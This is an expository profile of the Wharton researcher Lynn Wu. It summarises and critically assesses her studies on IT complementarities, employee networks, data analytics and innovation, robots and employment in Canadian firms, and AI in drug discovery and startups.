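# Lynn Wu: career and research on information technology, robots and AI in firms

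## Education and doctoral research at MIT

Lynn Wu is an associate professor of Operations, Information and Decisions at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. She studies how information technology, robots and artificial intelligence affect companies and their workers.

Wu earned all her degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her CV, the Wharton School's *Lynn L. Wu*, lists a bachelor's degree in finance with a minor in economics in 2002, and a bachelor's and a master's in computer science and electrical engineering, both in 2003. According to her faculty profile, the Wharton School's *Lynn Wu*, her first jobs were in software engineering and research at IBM and MIT's AI Lab. Her earliest listed paper, from 2001, is about a tool for managing meetings in a computerized room. She held a DuPont Presidential Fellowship from 2005 to 2008 and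 received a PhD in Management Science from the MIT Sloan School of Management in 2011. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson chaired her dissertation committee.

### Why computers pay off in some firms

Brynjolfsson directed MIT's Center for Digital Business, where his group wanted to know why computers raised productivity a lot in some firms and hardly at all in others. Computing is a general-purpose technology, meaning that many industries can use it and that it prompts further changes in how they work. Such technologies often disappoint for years. In a 2023 abstract on health care, listed on Stanford's profile page *Erik Brynjolfsson*, he and his co-author link the benefits of digital tools to accompanying changes in culture, leadership, workforce and workflow.

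Economists call this complementarity. Two practices are complements when adopting one raises the gain from adopting the other. In an invented example, a firm's employees each produce $100 of output an hour. Software that tracks their performance raises this to $102, bonuses for good performance raise it to $103, and the two together raise it to $112. The software therefore adds $2 an hour in a firm without bonuses and $9 in a firm with them. If half the firms in an industry paid bonuses, an economist looking only at industry totals would see an average gain of $5.50, which is wrong for every firm. The group therefore prefers firm-level evidence, which tracks individual companies instead of totals for an industry, region or country.

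Wu's most direct test of the idea examined a similar combination. In *Three-Way Complementarities*, Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012) studied human capital management software, which firms use to manage their staff, alongside performance pay and "HR analytics", the use of data to monitor and assess employees. Sinan Aral, by then at New York University, had also written his MIT dissertation, *Essays on information, technology and information worker productivity*, under Brynjolfsson. The three started from a principal–agent model, the standard description of an employer who pays for effort but cannot observe it directly. In this model, bonuses and good measurement each have little effect without the other, because the employer has to be able to tell who earned a bonus and something has to depend on what is measured.

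They combined 11 years of data on software adoption with a survey of pay and analytics practices at 189 firms. Firms with the software were about 6% more productive, and firms with all three practices were about 16% more productive, according to NYU Stern's press release *New Research Offers 3-Part Solution to Increase Worker Productivity*. Firms that adopted the software without the other practices benefited less from it.

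These are correlations, since nobody assigned the practices to firms at random, and prosperous firms may buy more software. Aral and colleagues checked for this by using the delay between buying a system and switching it on, which can last years. Productivity rose when the system went live, not when the firm bought it, which makes it hard to argue that success caused the buying. The check is weaker against the possibility that managers introduced other reforms at the same time as the software. Aral and colleagues thought the estimates were so large that some unmeasured practices were probably contributing.

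*Testing Three-Way Complementarities* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2009), an earlier conference version of the 2012 article, separated two possible effects of performance pay, making employees work harder and attracting better ones. It attributed the complementarity entirely to attracting better employees. The abstract of the 2012 article does not repeat this result. If the result is right, some of the 16% came from good workers choosing one employer over another, a gain that not every firm could have at once. The conference version earned a best-paper nomination in the economics track of the International Conference on Information Systems (ICIS) in 2009.

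### Contacts, billing and layoffs

In the dissertation, *Essays on social networks and information worker productivity*, Wu moved from studying firms to studying individuals. Wu used detailed records of who communicated with whom in high-tech companies to examine how much an employee's contacts matter for performance.

Sociologists had long argued that the best-placed employees have structurally diverse networks, in which most contacts do not know each other and so bring different information. Such networks are low in cohesion, the degree to which a person's contacts know each other. Studies had repeatedly found that people with diverse networks earn more and get better ratings. But researchers had rarely observed the information passing through these networks, and the causation could run the other way, because colleagues seek out star performers, whose networks then grow.

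The first essay addressed both problems and was published as *Social Network Effects on Productivity and Job Security* (Wu 2013). The figures below are from the article's December 2010 draft. About 8,000 employees of a large information technology firm volunteered their email, calendars and instant messages from January 2007 to January 2009, with the content encoded to protect their privacy. Wu focused on 2,038 consultants among them, for whom she also had data on the revenue each billed to clients every month.

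She measured networks with an index called constraint, devised by the sociologist Ronald Burt:

$$C_i = \sum_j \left(p_{ij} + \sum_q p_{iq}\,p_{qj}\right)^2$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of person *i*'s communication that goes to contact *j*, and the inner sum adds the indirect routes to *j* through other contacts *q*. Network diversity is one minus constraint. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a consultant divides her time equally among four colleagues. If the four never talk to each other, constraint is 0.25 and diversity is 0.75. If each of them instead divides their time equally among the other four people in the group, constraint rises to about 0.77 and diversity falls to 0.23, even though the consultant still has four contacts.

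Wu then analyzed the content of the messages with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. The model sorted the messages into 100 topics, and the number of topics in a person's messages measured information diversity. A "friendship index" measured the share of words such as "lunch", "coffee" and "football".

To test for causation, Wu used the introduction of an internal search engine for expertise. Employees typed in a subject and got a list of colleagues who knew about it, usually people outside their own circle. Consultants adopted the tool in different months, so she could compare the same person before and after. Their networks became more diverse after adoption, and they billed about $584 more a month, against an average of $11,842, after adjustment for the calendar month and past billing.

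The link between network diversity and revenue shrank a lot as the comparisons became stricter. Comparing consultants with one another gave a coefficient of 886, and following each consultant over time gave 733. Using only the variation in networks associated with adopting the tool gave 127, or 240 with a control for past billing. Of the last two estimates, only the 240 was significant at the 5% level. Much of the advantage that earlier studies credited to networks may therefore come from the kind of people who have them. Wu reads the first coefficient as $886 a month for each 1% rise in diversity, but the regression uses the logarithm of diversity, and on the usual reading a 1% rise would go with about $9 a month.

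Wu argues that the remaining effect is causal, and the before-and-after design is a real improvement on a simple comparison. Still, consultants chose when to adopt the tool, perhaps because a promising project needed it. The tool could also raise billing by helping consultants find the right expert quickly, whether or not it changed anyone's network. Wu replies that quicker access to information is what a diverse network provides. That is reasonable as theory, but it does not separate the tool's direct effect from the effect of network changes in the data.

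The results on content are correlations, and Wu treats them that way. Consultants billed more in months when their messages covered more topics. An increase of one standard deviation in information diversity was associated with roughly $190 to $250 of extra monthly revenue. The friendship index had no detectable relation to revenue.

The pattern reversed for layoffs. In January 2009 the firm cut about 8% of its workforce. Wu had no list of the people it dismissed, so she inferred one by comparing the staff directory before and after, leaving out offices that had closed. Consultants with more social talk in their earlier messages were more likely to keep their jobs, even after she allowed for how much they billed. The range of topics made no clear difference. Managers who had sat in the layoff meetings told her that employees were much safer if several people in the room knew them or spoke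 up for them than if nobody had heard of them.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on billing because Wu could not follow the same person through several layoffs. The size of the effect is also unclear. She reports an 11% increase in retention for a one-standard-deviation rise in the friendship index, which cannot mean percentage points because only about 5% of people in the data lost their jobs. Still, the evidence suggests that more sociable consultants were more likely to keep their jobs. Wu suggests that sociable employees may hold teams together in ways that billing does not capture, or that managers may protect their allies at the owners' expense. She found no sign that sociable consultants raised their contacts' billing, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

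In 2014, the article won the award for the best paper published in *Information Systems Research* in 2013 and the Association for Information Systems' best publication award.

### Experiments and wearable badges

Wu designed the second essay around randomization, which would settle much of the doubt about who adopts a tool and when. In three sets of field experiments at a large information technology firm, an online platform would help randomly chosen employees acquire particular kinds of networks, and Wu would compare their performance before and after. The abstract describes what she planned to show but contains no results, and her CV lists no article under the essay's title.

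Brynjolfsson later co-authored a much larger experiment, a 2022 study summarized on Stanford's page. It randomly varied how many weak ties LinkedIn suggested to more than 20 million members. Weaker ties led to more job moves, up to a point. This is causal evidence that the shape of a network matters for finding a job, but it doesn't show that it matters for job performance.

The third essay was about face-to-face conversation instead of electronic messages. Wu worked on it with Aral, Brynjolfsson, Ben Waber and Alex Pentland. Its main instrument was the sociometric badge, which employees wear and which uses sensors to record whom they talk to in person. The same group and one more colleague also wrote a paper on the badge. A group of workers at a large IT manufacturing firm wore badges for a month, and the researchers matched the records to detailed measures of performance.

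In this study, cohesion was associated with higher productivity, whereas earlier studies of email had found the reverse. The association was stronger for complex tasks. Asking many colleagues for information created disruptions, while frequent exchanges with a few close informants were associated with faster work. Wu and her co-authors attribute the difference from the email studies to the medium. They argue that email is good for collecting scattered facts, which favors varied contacts, while complicated knowledge is easier to share in person among people who know each other.

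The badge study differed from the email studies in its workers and their tasks as well as in the medium, and any of these differences might explain the result. For example, consultants looking for their next project may need contact with strangers more than people who configure computer systems do. In the badge study, conversations explained performance better than physical closeness did, so the pattern is probably not just an effect of sitting in the same part of the building. The evidence is still correlational and comes from one month in one firm.

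The badge paper won the best paper award at ICIS, almost certainly in 2008. Wu's profile on Wharton's site gives the year as 2009, but the CV there gives 2008 and links the award to a specific paper in the proceedings of the 29th conference, held that year. The CV's only entry for the 2009 conference is the nomination for the work on performance pay.

### Forecasting home sales from Google searches

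Wu and Brynjolfsson also tested a new kind of data, online searches, on a larger scale. People who intend to buy or sell a house often search online months beforehand, while official housing figures appear late. In *The Future of Prediction*, Wu and Brynjolfsson (2015) asked whether the searches could provide earlier information. They had presented a first version in 2009. Wu's CV dates the finished book chapter to 2014, but the volume is dated April 2015.

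The researchers deliberately used a simple method. A baseline model predicted home sales in each US state from past sales, past prices and population, with adjustments for the state and the season. A second model added Google's index of how often people searched for real estate agencies. The researchers fitted both models on data from 2006 to 2008, then tested their forecasts for the period from 2009 to the third quarter of 2011.

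Adding the searches to the model cut the average error for next-quarter sales from 18.5% of the true figure to 17.2%, an improvement of about 7%. The improvement was about 2% for current-quarter sales and between 2% and 3% for house prices. Prices are harder to predict because a search for an estate agent might come from a buyer, whose interest pushes prices up, or from a seller, whose house adds to supply. The searches helped most in states with many sales.

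The headline comparison was with forecasts by the National Association of Realtors, the trade body for American estate agents. Over ten quarters, the search model's forecasts of national sales had an average error of 8.4%, against 11.0% for the association's, a reduction of 23.6%. This is weaker evidence of the value of Google data than the 7% from the comparison with the baseline, because only that comparison isolates what the searches contributed. The Realtors' forecasts had been too high in 20 of 22 quarters, in a period that included one of the worst housing busts in recent American history, and a plain statistical model might have beaten them without any search data.

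These results are not causal claims, but they can still support forecasts as long as the relationship lasts. Wu and Brynjolfsson found that the searches still improved forecasts almost three years after their first predictions in January 2009. They warned, however, that people could flood Google with false queries once money depended on the index, and that a change in the search engine itself could make a set of keywords that had worked well less useful. The CV lists Google research awards to Wu and Brynjolfsson in 2008 and 2010, but no prize for the chapter.

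## Assistant professor at Wharton, 2012 to 2020

Wu joined the Wharton School in 2012 as an assistant professor in the Operations, Information and Decisions department. Wu's CV also lists research posts at MIT Sloan from 2011 to 2020 and at IBM Research from 2008 to 2017.

Her regular course, "Enabling Technologies", surveys emerging technologies for MBA students and undergraduates and assumes no technical background. According to the Wharton School's course descriptions, MBA students end the class by identifying new businesses that the technologies make possible. The fall undergraduate class concentrates on big data analytics, with some assignments in the programming languages Python or R.

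Her main senior collaborator was Lorin Hitt, a professor in the same department who had studied the returns to computers with Brynjolfsson since the 1990s. Much of their joint work also involved doctoral students. Wu was the main adviser of Bowen Lou, now at the University of Southern California, and Xiaoning Wang, now at the University of Texas at Dallas. She and Hitt supervised Fujie Jin, who went to Indiana University. Lou's dissertation won an award in 2021 from the Information Systems Society of INFORMS, a professional association for operations research and analytics, according to INFORMS's *Bowen Lou*.

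### Which firms gain from data analytics

Wu and Hitt wanted to know which firms benefit from hiring people who can analyze data. They again expected complementarity, meaning that analysts would be worth more to a firm whose work suits analysis.

In a 2015 conference paper, *How Do Data Skills Affect Firm Productivity*, Wu and Hitt used employees' skills to measure data analytics capability, a firm's ability to draw decisions from large data sets. They used more than 6 million résumés from 2007. A text-mining program matched job titles and descriptions to a list of skills, catching both direct mentions such as "analytics" and indirect ones such as "regression modeling". Because résumés give dates, Wu and Hitt could estimate how many people with data skills each firm employed in every year from 1987 to 2007. These people included financial analysts, consultants and customer service specialists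 as well as computer staff.

Information on the firms' practices came from a 2008 survey of personnel and technology chiefs at 331 large public companies. Eight questions covered process improvement, for example whether the company monitored its activities with well-defined metrics. Seven covered innovation, for example how long it took to introduce a new product. Wu and Hitt then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

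$$\ln(\text{Sales}_{it}) = \text{inputs}_{it} + \gamma D_{it} + \delta P_i + \theta\,(D_{it} \times P_i) + \text{controls}$$

The inputs are materials, capital and labor, $D_{it}$ is the data skill in firm *i* in year *t*, and $P_i$ is the firm's score for process improvement. The coefficient $\theta$ measures complementarity, which is how much the value of data skill rises with the firm's score.

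Neither data skills nor attention to processes alone was associated with higher productivity. But in process-oriented firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in data skills was associated with 3.34% higher productivity. In innovation-oriented firms, the estimate was negative but only borderline significant, and it was not significant in the fullest model. Neither pattern appeared when Wu and Hitt replaced data skills with general IT skills, so the result doesn't just reflect spending on computing.

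Successful firms can afford more analysts, which could produce the same correlation. To address this, Wu and Hitt used the supply of data skills at the companies from which each firm hired. A good supply there makes analysts easier to recruit but should not directly raise the firm's own sales. The process result held up under this test. A harder problem is that the study used managers' answers from 2008 to measure how their firms had worked as far back as 1987. Wu and Hitt argue that such practices change slowly, but that assumption is less secure over two decades.

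The seven questions behind the innovation result did not measure one thing well. Their Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how closely answers to a set of survey questions correlate, was 0.475, compared with 0.712 for the process questions. Some of the missing benefit could therefore be due to noise, or to averaging a benefit for one kind of innovation with no benefit for another.

Wu, Hitt and Lou (2020), in *Data Analytics, Innovation, and Firm Productivity*, found that the usefulness of analytics depended on the kind of innovation a firm pursued. They used the same survey and added the patents of more than 2,000 public companies. Analytics was again more common and more valuable in firms that concentrated on improving processes, and also in firms that combined existing technologies from a diverse set of fields in new ways. It appeared less useful for creating entirely new technologies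 or for combining technologies from only a few fields.

This changed Wu and Hitt's advice to firms. In 2015 they had suggested directing scarce analytical resources at operations, not at new products. By 2020 they were saying that analytics also helps with one large class of inventions.

Wu and her co-authors explain this by where data exist. Business processes leave records as a by-product, and analysts can search these for delays and waste. Recombining existing technologies is also a search problem, because the technologies are documented but no inventor can read everything in every field. In one of their examples, engineers put sensors on a race car and combined the readings with existing knowledge of chassis design. They arrived at an asymmetric chassis, because a race car turns more often in one direction than the other. If the technologies come from only a few fields, specialists probably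 know the possible combinations already. An entirely new technology has no customers or past performance to analyze. As Wu told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, "if something's so new, it probably didn't exist in data yet."

Wu added in the same interview that recombinations can be radical, and that easier recombination makes a new foundational technology more valuable because others can build on it sooner. So even a firm whose inventors gain nothing from analytics may benefit as analytics spreads.

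### Scattered and concentrated inventors

If analytics works by connecting distant ideas, it should help most where inventors don't already know about each other's work. Wu, Lou and Hitt (2019) tested this in *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation* by comparing firms whose inventors work in many separate groups with firms whose inventors form a few tight clusters. Google is their example of a decentralized firm and Apple of a centralized one. Small groups know their own problems well but often miss useful work elsewhere in the company. Centralized firms already have ways of sharing that work, so they should gain less from analytics.

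An earlier draft of *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation* describes how the researchers built a network for each firm in each year from 1988 to 2013 by linking any two employees who shared a patent. An algorithm divided each network into communities, and an index measured how widely the firm's inventors were spread across them. The method therefore reflects who actually works together, regardless of the firm's formal structure. For the years after 2007, the researchers supplemented the résumés with 3.7 million online job reviews.

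They also sorted patents by novelty. A patent could open a new technology class, combine existing classes in a new way, or reuse a known combination. In each case they recorded whether it was new to the firm or to the world.

Across 1,864 firms, data skills were more common where inventors were more dispersed, and they were linked to larger gains there. In a firm one standard deviation more decentralized than average, each extra standard deviation of data skill went with 2.2% higher productivity and 3.96% more patents for new combinations. Wu and her co-authors translate the patent gain into about four more patents a year, because the average firm had about 100. But a few giant companies pull that average up. The regression uses logarithms, and their average corresponds to only three or four such patents a year. For a firm of that size, the gain is about one extra patent every six years.

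The combination of analytics and decentralization had no measurable effect on patents that opened a class new to the world. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because such patents are so rare in the data that the test could not have detected a gain of 4%. The data also stop in 2013, before most of the recent progress in AI, so they can't show whether current systems help create new technologies.

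Wu and her co-authors separated inventors from other employees to check whose skills mattered. The estimated effects for employees who support the inventors and for inventors with data skills of their own are almost identical, 1.77% and 1.78%. The researchers conclude that the effect is stronger for the supporting employees, but that estimate is only more precise, partly because they could match few inventors to résumés.

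### Innovation after a stock market listing

Lou's dissertation, *Are Ideas Really Harder To Find?* (2021), included an essay on what happens to innovation after an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. An IPO raises money that could pay for research, but earlier studies had found that the quality of innovation usually falls afterwards. Wu, Lou and Hitt published the essay in 2025 as *Innovation Strategy After IPO*.

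According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study compared the patents of 1,080 firms that went public with those of 391 that stayed private, from 1988 to 2013. The researchers later extended the data to 2019 to cover newer machine learning. They used résumés, job postings and job reviews to track each firm's hiring of people with "AI analytics" skills, a term that covers data analysis and machine learning.

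The quality of innovations fell less at firms that acquired these skills after listing than at similar firms that did not. The difference was greater when the researchers counted only machine learning skills, and it came mainly from new combinations of existing technologies. In an earlier version with more than 2,000 firms, Wu and her co-authors also credited analytics with helping firms apply existing inventions to new problems. The abstract of the published article no longer includes this claim.

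Wu and colleagues also looked at three reasons for the decline. Listed companies have to meet quarterly profit targets and disclose more about their plans, and their managers gain less from a risky success because they share it with many new owners. Analytics eased the pressure from profit targets and disclosure but did little about the managers' incentives. It eased the disclosure pressure most in firms with long product cycles.

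This difference in the effect by cause makes the results more convincing than a single correlation would be. Still, a newly listed company that hires data scientists may have decided to keep inventing before hiring them, and comparing it with similar firms cannot fully rule this out. Wu expects generative AI to continue the pattern because she thinks large language models are mainly good at producing combinations.

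### Networks of firms, employees and investors

Wu also continued her dissertation work on networks. With Jin and Hitt, she applied the same measure of network diversity to companies, using employees' moves between firms in place of messages between people. A firm has a diverse hiring network if it recruits from companies that mostly do not recruit from each other. They published the study in 2018, and a draft is the first chapter of Jin (2016), *Essays on Social Media, Hiring Networks and Firm Performance*.

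The draft uses 474,511 job moves from a database of more than 10 million résumés. A one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity of a firm's IT hiring was associated with about 1% more output, in addition to the benefit of hiring from companies that use a lot of IT. Diversity in the hiring of other workers made no clear difference. The researchers reason that variety is useful in IT hiring because IT staff carry new techniques between firms. They suggest that other staff, who have to put new routines into practice, may do this better with colleagues who share their experience. They had predicted that a close-knit network would be better for hiring non-IT workers, but the data did not support this.

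To test for causation, they used cases where a company that a firm recruits from installs a large business software system. That company then starts hiring from new places, which changes the firm's wider network even if the firm does nothing. With this and related methods, the estimate for IT hiring rose from about 0.01 to 0.516, which would mean that a one-standard-deviation change raises output by more than half. Either the figure is a misprint or something is wrong with the method. The finding of about 1% is more believable, but it is a correlation.

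Wu returned to the kind of expertise search tool she had studied for her dissertation, this time with the information systems researcher Gerald Kane. Their 2021 article, *Network-Biased Technical Change*, uses three years of data on more than 1,000 employees of a large professional services firm. Employees who adopted the tool brought in more billable revenue, which Wu and Kane attribute to better connections and more varied information.

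Junior employees and women gained more than senior employees and men. Wu and Kane argue that women and junior staff had found it harder to reach knowledgeable colleagues through ordinary channels, and that the tool let them get around these barriers. But employees who already had well-placed networks also gained more than average, apparently because they could choose their contacts more strategically. In support of this account, the amount of communication rose more among women and junior staff, and less among people with strong networks. Such a tool can therefore reduce inequality by sex and rank while increasing inequality between the well connected and everyone else.

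Wang and Wu asked a similar question about venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in exchange for a share of them. Jin had found that startups active on Twitter raised more money from more investors. Wang and Wu used Twitter data and investment records from Crunchbase, a database of startups, to study who benefited most. In the abstract on the Wharton School's site, they report that Twitter use reduced the funding disadvantage of women and of founders with few ties to investors.

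They think tweets give investors information they would otherwise get through personal contacts. If so, Twitter should matter most when investors know least about a founder. The effect was indeed stronger for first-time entrepreneurs than for experienced founders, and stronger for attracting new investors than repeat investors. However, founders choose whether to tweet, and those who do it well may differ in other ways that investors value.

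In an experiment published in 2020, Wu and Charles Eesley randomly assigned participants in an online course for entrepreneurs to learn different strategies and work with different kinds of mentor. Participants who held to a strong, fixed vision gave better pitches but later had less revenue and funding. Those who combined an adaptable strategy with a mentor whose own network was structurally diverse had the best mix of short-run and long-run results. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the résumé studies, though it applies to very early startups.

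### Awards and tenure

In 2018 Wu received the Early Career Award of the Association for Information Systems, which recognizes outstanding contributions to research, teaching or service in the field. In 2019 Wu also received the Sandy Slaughter Early Career Award, which the INFORMS Information Systems Society gives to researchers who are on the way to making outstanding intellectual contributions.

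In 2019, Wu's study with Wang on Twitter and venture capital won the Kauffman Best Paper Award. It did not appear in a journal issue until 2024. Wharton also gave Wu its Dean's Teaching Award in 2019 and promoted her to associate professor with tenure in 2020.

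## Research on robots and artificial intelligence in firms

While Wu and Hitt were studying data analytics, journalists and economists were predicting that robots would destroy huge numbers of jobs. Their evidence came from totals for industries, regions and countries. Wu objected that firms, rather than industries, buy robots. Totals cannot show whether jobs disappeared at firms with robots or those without them.

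Wu studied robots in Canadian firms with Jay Dixon, an economist at Statistics Canada, and Bryan Hong, a management professor then at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. In *The Robot Revolution* (2021), they reported that firms investing in robots employed more people in total but fewer managers. The estimates below are from the version that Statistics Canada released in November 2020, *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon 2020). The published article's abstract gives the same main findings.

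### Finding robots in customs records

*The Effect of Robots on Firm Performance and Employment* (2020), a Statistics Canada article, uses customs records to identify Canadian firms that imported robots. Canada makes very little robot hardware, so almost every robot in a Canadian firm is imported. Customs records classify industrial robots separately from other machinery and give the value of each shipment. They also include the importer's business number, a government identifier that the researchers used to find the same firm in other official data. The records for 1996 to 2017 contain 3,085 businesses that imported robots, over half of which appeared to use them in production. The researchers left out sectors that mainly resold or leased robots.

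Customs codes can be wrong, so the researchers looked up the companies behind 95% of the total import value. Members of robotics trade associations accounted for 58% of the value. For another 19%, the main evidence was that the importer belonged to an industry known to use many robots, such as car manufacturing.

The researchers estimated each firm's stock of robots by adding up its robot purchases, assuming that a robot lasts 12 years. They used tax records to measure total employment at 168,729 firms with at least ten employees from 2000 to 2015. They took data on managers, skills and decision-making from a government survey of 3,981 workplaces from 2001 to 2006. The findings on who gained and who lost therefore come from a smaller and older dataset than the finding on total employment.

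The main analysis follows each firm over time and measures how its employment changed as its robot stock grew, compared with changes at other firms in the same years. A second analysis matches firms that adopted robots with firms that had none but were in the same industry and province and had similar finances, age and pay.

### More workers, fewer managers

Employment at the adopting firms was flat for five years before they first bought robots. It jumped in the year of purchase, and five years later it was about 14% above its level in the year before the purchase. In a news summary of the research, Statistics Canada (2020) puts the increase at 15% relative to the industry average.

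The table shows the change associated with doubling a firm's robot stock, calculated from the regression coefficients. These figures are much smaller than 15% because going from no robots to some is a much bigger change than doubling an existing stock.

| Employees | All firms | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| Managers | −5.4% | −4.9% |
| Non-managers | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| Low-skilled | +4.3% | +1.5% |
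| Middle-skilled | −5.8% | −2.1% |
| High-skilled | +1.1% | +1.3% |

In this study, low-skilled jobs require a high school education or less, middle-skilled jobs a trade qualification or associate degree, and high-skilled jobs a university degree. All the estimates are statistically significant, but the effects on low- and middle-skilled workers shrink by almost two-thirds when the researchers compare similar firms. Wu told Knowledge at Wharton that robots were "decimating" middle-skill work, or words to that effect, which is a strong description of the smaller estimate from comparing similar firms.

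The decline in managers is the more robust result because it hardly changes between the two comparisons. The raw figures are more dramatic, with the number of managers falling by 47% between 2001 and 2003 at workplaces with robots and not at all elsewhere. But the matched sample has only 1,746 yearly observations, so a few large reorganizations could account for much of that fall.

Dixon and colleagues offer two explanations. Robots do a task the same way every time, so firms need fewer people to check the work. The workforce also changes. One manager can oversee many people doing standardized, low-skilled work, while highly skilled employees often know their jobs better than their managers do and need advice more than supervision.

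The remaining managers supervised more people, but the average increase was small. A doubling of the robot stock was associated with about one extra subordinate for every four managers. Managers also lost authority, as decisions about training moved down to ordinary employees and the choice of production technology moved up to owners or corporate headquarters. Earlier information technology had generally moved decisions downward.

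In an earlier draft, also called *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, the researchers emphasized staff turnover, extra training and the hiring of managers from outside. The published abstract instead highlights span of control, better measurement of performance and more incentive pay for individuals. The last two topics connect the study to Wu's work with Aral and Brynjolfsson, in which bonuses benefited firms when they could also measure performance.

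Wu gives the example of a repair facility at an American electronics company. Once robots were doing some of the repairs at a steady pace, managers could see that many employees worked quickly in the morning, slowed down in the afternoon and crammed in repairs at the end of the day. The managers had not known this and changed the work process. Hong and Wu developed the point in a 2023 article for MIT Sloan Management Review, *How Robots Can Enhance Performance Management for Humans*. Another article in the magazine, *Why Robots Will Displace Managers — and Create Other Jobs*, covers the employment findings.

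Robot use was also associated with higher productivity. In the stricter models, a doubling of the robot stock was associated with about 0.5% more revenue from the same inputs. Statistics Canada's summary reports a 0.8% annual gain in output, but this may be a misreading of a coefficient of 0.008. The coefficient means that 1% more robot capital is associated with 0.008% more revenue.

Firms that bought robots put more weight on the quality of their products and services, but were no more likely to call cutting labor costs a strategic priority. Dixon and colleagues take this as evidence that firms did not simply decide to cut managers and then buy robots to replace them.

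### Growing firms and shrinking competitors

The firms that adopted robots might have grown without them. Their employment was flat before they bought robots, so a long-running expansion is unlikely, but a firm that wins a big contract may buy robots and hire people in the same year. Employment would then jump even if the robots had not caused the hiring.

To deal with this, the researchers used the falling price of robots. As robots became cheaper, industries had more reason to buy them if many of their workers in 1995 had jobs that required skilled hands but little verbal ability. The estimate based on this variation is the same as the one from matched firms. However, the method gives every firm in an industry the same value in a given year, so anything else that changed in manual industries as robot prices fell could also affect the result. The main findings held up when the researchers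 checked separately for import competition from China and the United States. The employment estimate was positive in all ten industry groups they examined, but statistically significant at the 5% level in only six.

The industry studies found job losses, and one cited by Dixon found that each robot replaced roughly six American workers. Wu reconciles these losses with the growth at firms that use robots by arguing that firms without robots lose business to those firms and then cut staff. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, she attributed all the job losses in the Canadian data to firms without robots.

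The November 2020 version of the study mentions losses at competitors as a possibility but includes no estimate of what happens to a firm when its competitors buy robots. The published abstract doesn't report one either.

Wu's explanation also implies that her estimate may overstate how many jobs adopters add, because they take business from the firms they are compared with. Suppose two competitors each employ 100 people. One buys robots and grows to 110, and the other loses business and shrinks to 90. Comparing them gives a gap of 20 jobs, although the adopter added only 10 and the industry as a whole added none. The matched analysis compares firms in the same industry and province, where such competition is likely to be strongest, and its employment estimate is twice as large as the one for all firms. Matching also changes which firms are in the sample, so the larger estimate is only weak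 evidence of this overstatement.

Later research supports Wu's account of adopters' competitors. In *Robots and Workers* (2025), forthcoming in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen used Dutch import records from 2009 to 2020 to identify 218 firms that had bought robots. Compared with similar firms, the adopters increased output by about 15% and hours worked by 4.3%. When competitors' adoption rose by one standard deviation, hours at firms without robots fell by 6%. The paper cites similar findings from France and Spain.

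The Dutch study also followed individual employees, which the main Canadian analysis did not do. After a firm adopted robots, hourly wages fell by about 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do and rose by about 3.4% for other workers. Part of this difference came from the kinds of people these firms employed. When the study tracked the same workers over time, the fall was 1% and the rise was 1.5%.

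The two studies' findings differ for workers with little education. In Canada, firms with robots hired more low-skilled workers. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu and colleagues found losses for exposed workers, whether they defined exposure by routine manual jobs, replaceable tasks or low education. The Dutch losses included fewer hours and a lower chance of staying employed as well as lower wages, so the difference probably isn't just that headcount and wages can move in different directions. It might come from the period studied, since the Canadian skill data end in 2006, or from the way each country's firms use robots.

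Together, the studies make it likely that firms with robots usually grow. They do not show that robots create jobs overall, because those firms take some of their growth from competitors. The Canadian data all predate generative AI, and many of the robots did narrow factory work. Robots for car assembly lines made up 46% of the value of the Canadian robot stock in 2008 and 26% in 2017.

### Drug discovery

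Wu's research on AI in the drug industry, like her analytics studies with Hitt and Lou, examined what kind of innovation a technology helps. Lou and Wu's *AI on Drugs* (2021) examined how well drug companies identified new drug–target pairs for preclinical research. A drug–target pair is a compound and the molecule in the body on which it acts.

According to the abstract on the Wharton School's site, companies with more AI capability found more such pairs. The effect was greatest for drugs of medium chemical novelty and for drugs whose mechanism against a disease was already known. AI helped less with completely new compounds, "me-too" drugs that differ little from existing ones, and diseases with no existing therapy.

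As with analytics, the likely reason is the data available. A model has few earlier examples to learn from when a compound is completely new, and there is little left to discover when a drug nearly copies an existing one.

Most of the benefit came from employees who understood both AI and drug discovery, not from those with only AI skills. Lou and Wu explain that building a useful tool takes repeated rounds in which drug discovery specialists judge the results and help improve the model.

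The study measures drug candidates at the preclinical stage, before any tests in people, so it does not show that AI produced more approved medicines. Because it came out before ChatGPT, its finding about completely new compounds may not hold for current systems.

### Startups that test their products

In *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, Wang and Wu (2025) studied why AI helps some startups develop new products but not others. They expected AI to help more when combined with the lean startup method, in which a company tests its ideas on customers early and often instead of following a fixed business plan.

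The method has two main parts. In prototyping, a company shows customers a basic version of a product to find out whether anyone wants it. In controlled experimentation, it compares versions of an existing product, for example by randomly assigning users to see one of two designs. Wang and Wu also divide AI by purpose into discovery-oriented AI, which companies use to look for new opportunities such as unmet demand, and optimization-oriented AI, which they use to improve or automate something they already do.

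One of their examples is Genki Forest, a Chinese drinks company that began with tea. It used AI to analyze social media and learned that young people were worried about sugar. It then tested prototypes of several low-sugar drinks and, based on the reactions, moved from tea to a zero-sugar sparkling water that became a bestseller.

The data cover about 1,800 Chinese startups from 2011 to 2020, roughly a third of them software companies. Wang and Wu measured AI and the lean startup method by searching for relevant keywords in job advertisements, news reports and the companies' posts on WeChat, China's dominant social media platform. They counted software copyrights and product trademarks as new products. They treated a software copyright for version 1.0 as a first release and those for higher version numbers as improvements.

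Discovery-oriented AI combined with prototyping was associated with more first releases, and optimization-oriented AI combined with experiments was associated with more improved versions. In software, each combination was associated with about half an additional product a year or slightly less. The opposite pairings were not associated with more products, and sometimes were associated with fewer. This pattern is evidence against the explanation that the more productive startups just had more money or better staff, because such startups would probably do well with every pairing. The link between discovery-oriented AI and prototyping was also stronger in industries where more startups failed, which fits the idea that the two reduce uncertainty about what customers want.

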